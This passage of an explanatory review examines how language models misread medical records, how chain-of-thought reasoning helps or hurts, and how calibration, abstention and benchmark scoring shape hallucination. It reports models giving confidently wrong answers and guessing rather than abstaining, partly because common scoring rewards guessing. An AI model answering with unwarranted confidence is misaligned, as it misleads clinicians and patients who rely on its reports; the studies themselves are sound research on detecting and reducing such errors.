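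| Time | "Took warfarin until 2019" | The patient takes warfarin |
| Value without context | "Creatinine 1.4, was 3.0 last week" | The patient's kidney function is getting worse |
| Cause | "Amoxicillin started Monday. Rash on Wednesday, cause unclear" | The patient is allergic to amoxicillin |

Larger models interpret abbreviations better. "PAC" can mean post-anaesthesia care or picture archiving and communication, the system that stores scans. In *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's early LLaMA model recognised the first meaning 60% of the time, and the 65-billion-parameter version 89%. A wrong expansion is a misreading only if the surrounding text makes the meaning clear; otherwise the prompt is ambiguous.

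Negation errors made up 30% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found in GPT-4's notes. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had emergency doctors check 100 summaries that GPT-4 wrote from real notes. One summary reported a negative result as positive for the HINTS examination, an eye-movement test that helps distinguish a stroke from an inner ear problem. Questions containing "not" also cause errors. Pan and colleagues reversed exam questions that models had answered correctly, for instance by asking which option is not the treatment, and the models then got an average of 60% wrong. Software had chosen the changes to make the models fail, so the 60% figure does not apply to ordinary questions.

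Models can also change details about relatives. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* describes a model that turned "mother" in a Korean interview note into "grandmother". Of the statements the model drew from the Korean notes, 30.2% had no support in the text, compared with 13.4% when it worked from English translations. The facts were the same in both languages, so much of the difference probably came from how well the model read Korean.

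Errors about time often turn a plan or a past event into a current fact. In the emergency summaries, GPT-4 twice gave an interim plan as the final one, and once reported that a patient had received acetaminophen when a doctor had only ordered it. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) tested a system that builds timelines from mental health records. Reviewers found 608 time errors in 52 notes, and only two notes had none. In 151 cases, the system assigned a drug to the admission when the patient had been taking it before then.

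A laboratory value means little without its unit, normal range and earlier results. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), by Liao, Franco and colleagues, the small medical model BioMistral-7B answered that a patient's haemoglobin "did not improve" from 9.0 to 11.6. It copied both numbers correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that the model in a Taiwanese nursing handover tool sometimes gave an average temperature that was not in the record. Better prompts did not make the developers confident enough in its output, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and had the software display the original readings.

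Confusing sequence with cause is harder to spot because the order of events may be correct. One of GPT-4's emergency summaries attributed a headache to changes after surgery, though the doctor's note did not give that explanation. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* illustrates the general problem by inferring "high fever indicates bacterial infection" from "many patients with high fever improved after antibiotics". Some of those patients might have had viral infections that would have cleared without treatment. The survey uses the example to show that later evidence can overturn such a conclusion.

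### When written reasoning helps

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It could prevent misreading because the model bases each new sentence partly on those it has already written. If it first writes "the scan on Tuesday ruled out pneumonia", the deciding fact appears shortly before the diagnosis in the text the model is working from.

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested chain of thought on 11 models and seven tasks covering medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. Chain of thought significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, from 87.6% to more than 97%.

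On real clinical text, by contrast, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered average scores for 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) tested in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The study used patient records, case reports and online consultations for 87 tasks in nine languages, including finding drugs and diagnoses in notes and answering questions about them. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 points out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3, while weaker models generally lost more.

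The loss grew with the length of the reasoning. GPT-4o's loss relative to its direct answers to the same items rose from roughly 5% for the shortest chains to 15% for the longest. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) appeared more often in chains that led to wrong answers. In a separate check of three difficult tasks, OpenAI's o3 judged that 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's contained a hallucination. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample of these judgements noticed cases where the models had treated past conditions as current.

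Some of the loss may come from the tasks' format and scoring rather than from misreading. Many tasks required an answer in a strict format, and others were scored on how closely the wording matched a reference answer. A model that wrote a long explanation first had more opportunity to depart from the required format or the reference wording. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 may also have reasoned when the prompt asked only for an answer, which would make the comparison less clear for them.

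The two studies can both be right, because they tested different skills. An exam question may require a model to combine a symptom, a test result and a rule, and writing out the steps helps. Finding a drug's dose in a note mostly requires copying the right phrase, and extra steps give the model more chances to change it. Neither study tested the same models on both kinds of task, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

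### How an early error spreads

Written reasoning can also make a misreading worse. Suppose a record lists a heart attack under "Family history", and the model begins its reasoning with "The patient has had a heart attack." The next steps may be sound: patients who have had a heart attack usually need certain drugs, this patient takes none of them, so the doctor should prescribe them. The recommendation is wrong because the model treated its own first sentence as part of the record.

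Pan and colleagues give this as the reason that seven models with explicit reasoning, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hallucinated slightly more than models without it (68.7% against 64.7% on prompts chosen for their difficulty). The reasoning models made more logic errors (26% against 22%) and more often neglected or distorted the information given (20% against 15.6%), but they were better at following instructions and avoiding unsafe recommendations.

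This is weaker evidence than a comparison of one model with and without reasoning, because the two groups also differed in developer, size and training. The researchers also did not change the first step of a chain to see whether the error disappeared. The mechanism is plausible because a model conditions on its own earlier text, but a difference of four percentage points between groups does not show how often it occurs.

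### How many errors come from misreading

In the study by Kim and colleagues, physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. If this holds more widely, training a model on more medical text would not fix most of its remaining errors. Heydari and Alavi urge caution about the figure because it comes from one study and one set of test material.

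The choice of tasks may also have raised the figure. The physicians annotated answers about published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the tasks included putting events in order, interpreting laboratory results and proposing diagnoses. Asking a model to order events can be expected to produce errors of chronology. The physicians also had to infer the cause of each error from the answer. To separate poor reasoning from missing knowledge, they would have needed to ask the model about the relevant fact separately.

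Misreading accounted for a much smaller share of the errors in the emergency summaries. Williams and colleagues called a false statement an "inaccuracy" if the correct information was in the note and a "hallucination" if it was not, so their inaccuracies correspond to misreadings. Misreadings appeared in 10% of GPT-4's summaries, while 42% contained additions with no basis in the note. In total, there were ten misreadings and 48 additions. Fifteen of the additions were guesses at words the hospital had removed to protect privacy, and these guesses would not occur in normal use. Without them, misreadings made up ten of 43 errors, or 23%.

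The two results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. GPT-4 often invented follow-up appointments, which is neither a misreading nor a gap in medical knowledge. The tasks also differed, since summarizing an 800-word note requires less inference than interpreting a difficult published case. Misreading therefore seems likely to matter more when a model has to work out what happened than when it only has to condense a short note.

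Misreadings may do slightly more harm than additions. An emergency physician rated the potential harm of each error in GPT-4's summaries from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.70 for misreadings and 0.42 for additions. There were only ten misreadings, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Removing the familiar answer

A model may answer a medical question correctly because it recognises the usual answer, without working through the case. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using exam questions from MedQA. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. They then asked six models to answer both versions, reasoning step by step.

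| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The table groups three models because the paper's text and its own table disagree about which of them had which drop.

A model that works out the answer from the case should detect that no listed option matches it, whereas one that selects the option most often associated with the symptoms will choose a wrong one. The large drops therefore suggest that the original scores depended partly on recognising the right answer among the options. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which suggests that training a model to reason reduces this dependence.

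DeepSeek-R1 still answered 57 of the 68 altered questions correctly, so the test does not show that the models were only matching patterns. The new version is also harder, because a model has to reject every specific option instead of recognising the right one. Even a model that reasons correctly might avoid "none" if that option was rarely right in the exam questions it was trained on. Without a group of doctors answering the same questions, the test cannot show how much of the drop came from the added difficulty.

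Newer models still have some of this weakness. GPT-5.2 often failed to choose "None of the above" when Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer, although those cases were unusually difficult.

### Questions about discharge summaries

*Med-HEAL* tests reading more directly, with 962 questions about real discharge summaries from a US hospital database. Liao and colleagues collected BioMistral-7B's errors and sorted them with GPT-4o. Their examples of error types include giving an initial suspicion of pneumonia as the final diagnosis when doctors had confirmed heart failure, and reporting an operation from the first admission as part of the second.

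BioMistral answered 74.1% of questions correctly when the record contained one discharge summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. GPT-4o labelled 82.2% of the wrong answers as incomplete reasoning and only 5.2% as containing fabricated sources, though an answer could have several labels. Liao and colleagues conclude that most errors came from a failure to combine evidence. But BioMistral can handle only about 4,000 tokens, and long summaries can take up most of that limit. Some of the decline may have occurred because the records exceeded the limit, rather than because the model misread the later notes.

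The researchers then had models check their own work. Each model answered a question, looked for the most serious error in its answer and, if it found one, wrote a new answer with the help of a similar example. It kept the new answer unless it judged the original better. The table gives accuracy after a statistical correction for GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge.

| Model | First answer | After self-checking |
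|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 76.9% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 98.0% |

The improvements for BioMistral and Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompts had inconsistent effects across the five models, which fits the mixed evidence from the larger studies.

Qwen3-8B is about the same size as BioMistral but answered twice as many questions correctly, so small size does not necessarily lead to poor reading. The exact scores are uncertain because the correction for the judge's mistakes relies on a sample of 100 answers, only 13 of which were wrong.

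### How well newer models read

The claim that language models have limited interpretive ability is now out of date for short, self-contained cases, although many results from 2023 to 2025 support it. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam.

More reasoning also seems to reduce misreading of exam questions. Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, gave 193 questions from a British physicians' exam three times each to GPT-5.2's fast mode and its slower "Thinking" mode. The fast mode was 94.8% accurate and the slower mode 97.2%. Reviewers who did not know which mode had produced an answer attributed nine of the fast mode's 30 errors to misreading the question, compared with three of the slower mode's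 16. They attributed one error in the fast mode and three in the slower mode to flawed reasoning. This pattern is consistent with reasoning correcting some misreadings and carrying others forward, but the fast mode's nine misreadings involved only three questions.

Real records are much harder. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to fill in a national heart registry from the records of 25 patients, with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 handling simpler questions. Each prompt included the registry's definition of the item and only the types of document likely to contain the answer. Average accuracy was 96.1% on whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, but 62.0% on when events happened.

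| Registry question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diabetes, high blood pressure | 100% |
| Previous heart attack | 68% |
| Date and time of discharge | 60% |
| Date and time of arrival | 20% |
| Reason for the visit to the cardiac catheter laboratory | 12% |

In a study by Carta Healthcare, a company that abstracts patient records, two trained human abstractors agreed on about 98% of all answers before discussing them, so most of the questions had an answer that could be found in the records. The researchers did not record agreement separately for questions about timing, only four of which had enough answers to analyse. A patient's arrival time may also differ between an ambulance handover, a triage note and a bill. A model that picks the wrong one has read a time correctly but chosen the wrong document.

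Models can perform much better on simpler searches. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), about 3% of 1,664 answers contained a clinically significant error. The true rate is probably slightly higher, because an oncologist reviewed only the answers that an automatic grader had marked as wrong.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that scoring tools rarely test reasoning about time. TIMER-Eval does, but it doesn't test whether a model can tell that a new entry replaces an old one instead of adding to it. A reader needs this skill to produce a correct list of current drugs from several years of notes.

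None of these studies tested the leading models released in autumn 2026, which may do better. In the available results, recent models usually interpret a clear sentence about a patient correctly but are much less reliable at using several documents to establish when or why something happened, so "limited interpretive ability" is too broad a criticism.

### Checking for a misreading

An investigator should first find the passage that contains the correct fact. If there is no such passage, the model did not misread the record. Otherwise, the investigator can give the model only that passage and repeat the question several times. Correct answers suggest that the model can interpret the passage but fails to use it when given the full record. If the error remains, the wording is a more likely cause, and the investigator can write abbreviations in full or change "no evidence of embolism" to "the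 scan ruled out an embolism".

Reversing a fact in the record is a stricter test. If the model reports an embolism both when the record contains "no evidence of embolism" and when it contains "evidence of embolism", it is not using the negation. To test causation the same way, the investigator can change the dates in the record of the patient with the rash so that the rash appears before the first dose of amoxicillin. If the model still attributes the rash to the drug, it is not using the order of events.

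When the model has written out its reasoning, the investigator can correct the first false statement and let the model continue from there. If the final answer becomes correct, the false statement probably caused the original error. This test is limited because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

A second language model cannot safely replace a person in these checks. The reviewers of the mental health timelines found 175 cases in which the system had tied long-standing facts, mostly drugs taken before admission, to the admission. A language model acting as judge missed 169 of them.

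## Confidence that does not match accuracy

A model that lacks a fact or has misread a record can still avoid a false statement by abstaining. To abstain at the right times, it needs a measure of confidence that is high when its answers are right and low when they are wrong. Clinicians also need this measure to judge when to trust the model. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The physicians had AI training and could choose whether to consult the model.

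### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

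Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions, 60 of them with 95% confidence and 40 with 70% confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Both groups are overconfident, so the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points.

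Calibration error does not measure how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0. A model that never hallucinates can still have the worst possible calibration error, if it is always right but reports 0% confidence.

Calibration error also does not show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 72 of 100 answers right. If it had reported 72% confidence every time, its calibration error would be 0, but its confidence would not help a clinician tell which 28 answers were wrong. Researchers measure this separation with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC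 of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; the model in the example has an AUROC of 0.62.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

Software can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities the model computes for its next token. If a model must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter and gives "C" a probability of 90%, software can use that figure as the model's confidence in "C". A user can also ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is more generated text and need not match the probabilities.

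*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compares token probabilities with stated confidence on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. In 2024, nine models each answered with a letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows the AUROC for five of them.

| Model | Stated confidence | Probability of the letter |
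|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The models' stated confidence was of little use because it hardly varied. They usually gave a multiple of five above 80, whether they were right or wrong. GPT-3.5 typically gave 100, and it stated a confidence above 98 for 91% of its wrong answers.

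The letter's probability worked better, but it was far too high to take at face value. The best cut-off for GPT-4o was a probability that rounds to 100%. GPT-4o got 98% of answers right above this cut-off and 66% below it, so even a probability slightly below certainty was a useful warning.

Measuring a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its answer works better for exam questions than for clinical conversations, because a free-text answer can have many correct wordings and the model divides its probability among them. Many developers also keep these probabilities private. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not release them for its reasoning models.

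### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, since "It targets KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12C is the target" mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* therefore groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The method then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

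semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

In the simplest version, *p* is each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib ten times. Six answers mean KRAS G12C and four mean KRAS G12D. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.3 if all ten differed.

The paper tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one on life sciences. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model to rate the truth of its own answer scored 0.70. In one example, Llama 2 70B gave a different function for the protein STARD10 each time, and the high entropy correctly indicated that it was guessing.

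The models in that comparison date from 2023. The method can also raise a false alarm when two answers differ only in how specific they are, such as when one gives a full date and the other only the year. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) adds that the groups can depend on the order in which software compares the answers, and that errors in judging equivalence distort the result. Such errors are easy to make with medical answers, because "5 mg daily" and "5 mg daily if kidney function is normal" overlap without being equivalent.

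Wang and colleagues compared all three sources on one small model, Qwen3-8B, using US licensing questions. Agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.68, and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59. The average probability of the words in each answer had an AUROC of 0.40, so wrong answers tended to have more probable wording than right ones. This average includes the model's explanation, whereas Bentegeac and colleagues used only the probability of the answer letter. An explanation can use very predictable words and still support the wrong option.

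### Unanimous wrong answers

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. In the test of Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed on 59% of the licensing questions, and 100 of these 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, the model's answers were unanimous 29% of the time, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by agreement and also found o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models overconfident on clinical problems.

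Wang and colleagues attribute unanimous errors to misconceptions learned in training, but they did not examine the training data. A model could also give the same wrong answer eight times because it misread the question the same way each time.

They tried to expose these errors by searching for documents that contradicted each unanimous answer and asking the model again. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it had been right. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed no majority answer on its own, so the changes depended on the documents.

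Most of the wrong answers survived this challenge. The researchers combined the challenge with a check on whether the model's eight explanations supported one another, then set a rule for when to answer. On the licensing questions, the rule let through 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. This cut the error rate by a third, but the system had to withhold the other 45%. The test covered only multiple-choice questions and three small models.

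### Why a calibrated model can still hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala proved that calibrated pretrained models must hallucinate, yet many authors attribute hallucination to overconfidence, which is a failure of calibration. Both claims can be true because they concern different quantities.

The proof concerns the probabilities with which a pretrained model generates statements. A model that gives each possible date of an unknown birthday a probability of 1/365 is well calibrated. But the software then picks a single date, and the reader sees a sentence such as "born on 3 May" without the probability. That statement is almost certainly false even though the model is calibrated.

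A model is overconfident when it expresses more confidence than its accuracy supports. It can express confidence with a figure, such as "95% sure", or by stating an answer with no sign of doubt. If a model guessed a day of the year and said the guess had a 1 in 365 chance of being right, its stated confidence would be accurate, although the guess would probably be wrong.

A finished product can be calibrated in what it tells users but miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. In the earlier birthday example, with a singleton rate of 20%, a model with no miscalibration had to make false statements at least 18% of the time. Under the theorem, a model can lower that rate to 3% only if its miscalibration is at least 0.15. It can reach that level of miscalibration by replying "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that finished models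 should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) confuse the two quantities in their survey, *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*. They cite the proof to support the idea that hallucination coincides with misplaced confidence, and that reducing overconfidence reduces hallucination. The idea may be right, but the proof shows that, for the kind of calibration it uses, less miscalibration means a higher minimum rate of false statements.

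### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* points and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above 0.

If each wrong answer instead loses *L* points, answering scores an average of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, answering raises the average score only when the model is more than 75% confident. The model in the calibration example should then answer the 60 questions on which it is 95% confident and leave the other 40 unanswered.

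| Cost of an error | Score for answering all 100 | Score for withholding the less confident 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 48 |
| 3 | −12 | 12 |
| 9 | −180 | −60 |

With no penalty, withholding answers lowers the score from 72 to 48. With a penalty of 3, it raises the score from −12 to 12. In the last row, a penalty of 9 requires 90% confidence. Because the model is poorly calibrated, it still answers the 60 questions, although its accuracy on them is only 80%. It would do better to abstain on every question and score 0.

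Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They also show that ranking models by accuracy can favour a less reliable one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it abstained on the rest.

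GPT-5-mini could still guess. When the researchers told both models that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

### An experiment with stated marking rules

They argue that a fixed penalty is not enough because a model has no information about how serious an error is unless someone states it. A wrong drug dose, for example, matters more than a wrong guess about an acronym. They propose "open rubrics", which put the marking rule in the prompt.

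To test the idea, they gave SimpleQA to four models with and without a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and checks whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows each model's average score per question without the method and then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
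|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary marking, the method reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's score, so a developer who wanted a high ranking would reject it. When the marking rule was stated, the method raised every score. Part of this result follows from the design, because when errors carried no penalty, the method chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

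Judging by the published scores, when the prompt contained no rule, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, GPT-5 on 7%, Grok 4 on 4% and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%. Only Claude's accuracy rose much when the prompt told the models to guess, because the others were already answering almost every question.

The models remained overconfident even when told the scoring rule. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

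The experiment shows that the marking rule can determine whether a safer method looks better or worse. It does not show that past leaderboards caused today's hallucinations, because it did not involve training models under different rules. The fine-tuning study by Gekhman and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of training. Their model made far fewer errors when its training data had "I don't know" in place of answers it had not already learned.

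### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined what determines whether the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or refuses a question. The researchers traced features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable ideas. One set of features is active by default when a user asks a question, and promotes a reply such as "I can't answer that". Another set responds to familiar people and things, and suppresses the refusal.

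When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name activates the familiarity features and the model answers "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features while asking about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

The same failure can occur without interference when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The familiar name suppressed the refusal, even though the model had no correct title to give.

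If drug names work the same way, a rare interaction of a common drug would be especially risky, because the familiar name would suppress refusal even when the model doesn't know the interaction, though the study did not test this. The default refusal also cannot be very strong in clinical prompts, since the models that Omar and colleagues tested elaborated on invented tests and signs in at least half of cases. Those invented terms appeared among ordinary clinical details, which may have made the whole case look familiar.

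### Stated confidence by specialty

Newer models state their confidence more accurately than the models in the 2024 tests, though not equally well in every field. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 exam questions from each of 20 medical specialties. After answering each question, the models rated their certainty from 0 to 100.

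| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident.

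The average calibration error was lowest for questions about skin (0.041) and highest for social and preventive medicine (0.141), where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that social and preventive medicine has more ambiguous answers and depends more on context, but they did not control for difficulty. Small samples also inflate the figures. With 100 questions and 90% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap between confidence and accuracy of two or three percentage points by chance, and splitting the answers into groups adds more. This could explain much of the error on skin questions but not the error on preventive medicine.

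Boie and colleagues write that a calibration error of 0.10 means the model makes confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. This holds only if the model is overconfident throughout. A model that is always right but reports 90% confidence also has a calibration error of 0.10.

### Medical questions that call for abstention

Recognising when none of the answers offered is correct is a separate skill. Griot and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) tested it with a benchmark called MetaMedQA and concluded that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of their own knowledge, needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test on two OpenAI models, one very small and one much more capable.

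| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Recognised that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that the answer was unknown | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answer letters in 2024, although on different questions. The general claim that models lack awareness of when they are wrong is therefore out of date. But good calibration on ordinary questions does not guarantee that a model will abstain on unanswerable ones. GPT-5.5 still missed almost half of the questions with no known answer, and its average confidence was high when it was wrong.

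Machcha and colleagues studied what makes models abstain. They took two sets of medical exam questions and added an option to abstain, removed a key detail, or did both. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which lists enough answer options to include the right one at least 90% of the time, so a longer list means the model is less certain.

Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty more than removing the key detail did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Some of the increase may be an artefact, since the list has one more possible entry when there is an extra option.

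Human reviewers then judged a sample of questions with a detail removed, and considered abstention appropriate for 77.6% of them. The model abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where they considered it appropriate. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time, from which the paper concludes that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. That conclusion is less secure than the finding that the model seldom abstains, because a model that abstained at random would have been right about 77.6% of the time. The percentages also fit a sample as small as 49 questions with seven abstentions, five of them appropriate.

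Training can improve a model's ability to recognise uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise an uncertain diagnosis in hospital records. The best model without special training was 5.7% accurate. After fine-tuning for the task, accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 65.8%. This suggests that ordinary models fail to flag uncertainty at least partly because developers don't train them to do it.

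### Changing confidence as new facts arrive

Clinicians also have to adjust their confidence during a case. Script concordance tests measure this by presenting a case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adding a new fact. The test-taker judges whether the fact makes the diagnosis or treatment more or less appropriate, and the score depends on agreement with an expert panel.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which McCoy and colleagues later published in *NEJM AI*, gave 750 such questions to four models. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The reasoning model, o1-preview, did worse than GPT-4o, although it usually does better on medical exams.

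According to ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy concluded that advanced models often misjudge uncertainty, give too much weight to trivial details and fail to update their conclusions. The article adds that some training meant to make models more helpful had increased their overconfidence. The scores are indirect evidence because they measure agreement with experts, not how well confidence matches accuracy. All four models date from 2024.

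### How often current models guess

The newest figures come from AA-Omniscience, a general knowledge test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the test reports how often the model guessed instead of abstaining.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models released within a few months of one another differ more than tenfold in how readily they guess, so capable models do not have to guess often.

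The firm calls this figure a "hallucination rate", but it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and answers 59% of the rest wrongly is wrong on about 12% of all questions. One that answers 40% correctly and 11% of the rest wrongly is wrong on about 7%, but it leaves more than half unanswered. A clinical test could also rank the models differently, because the facts tested, the records provided and the option to search all affect how often a model needs to abstain.

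### Checking whether a model should have abstained

An investigator can begin by asking the original question about ten times in new conversations and grouping the answers by meaning. Answers that differ in meaning suggest that the model was guessing. If every conversation produces the same false answer, the model may still have been overconfident, but repeating the question cannot show this.

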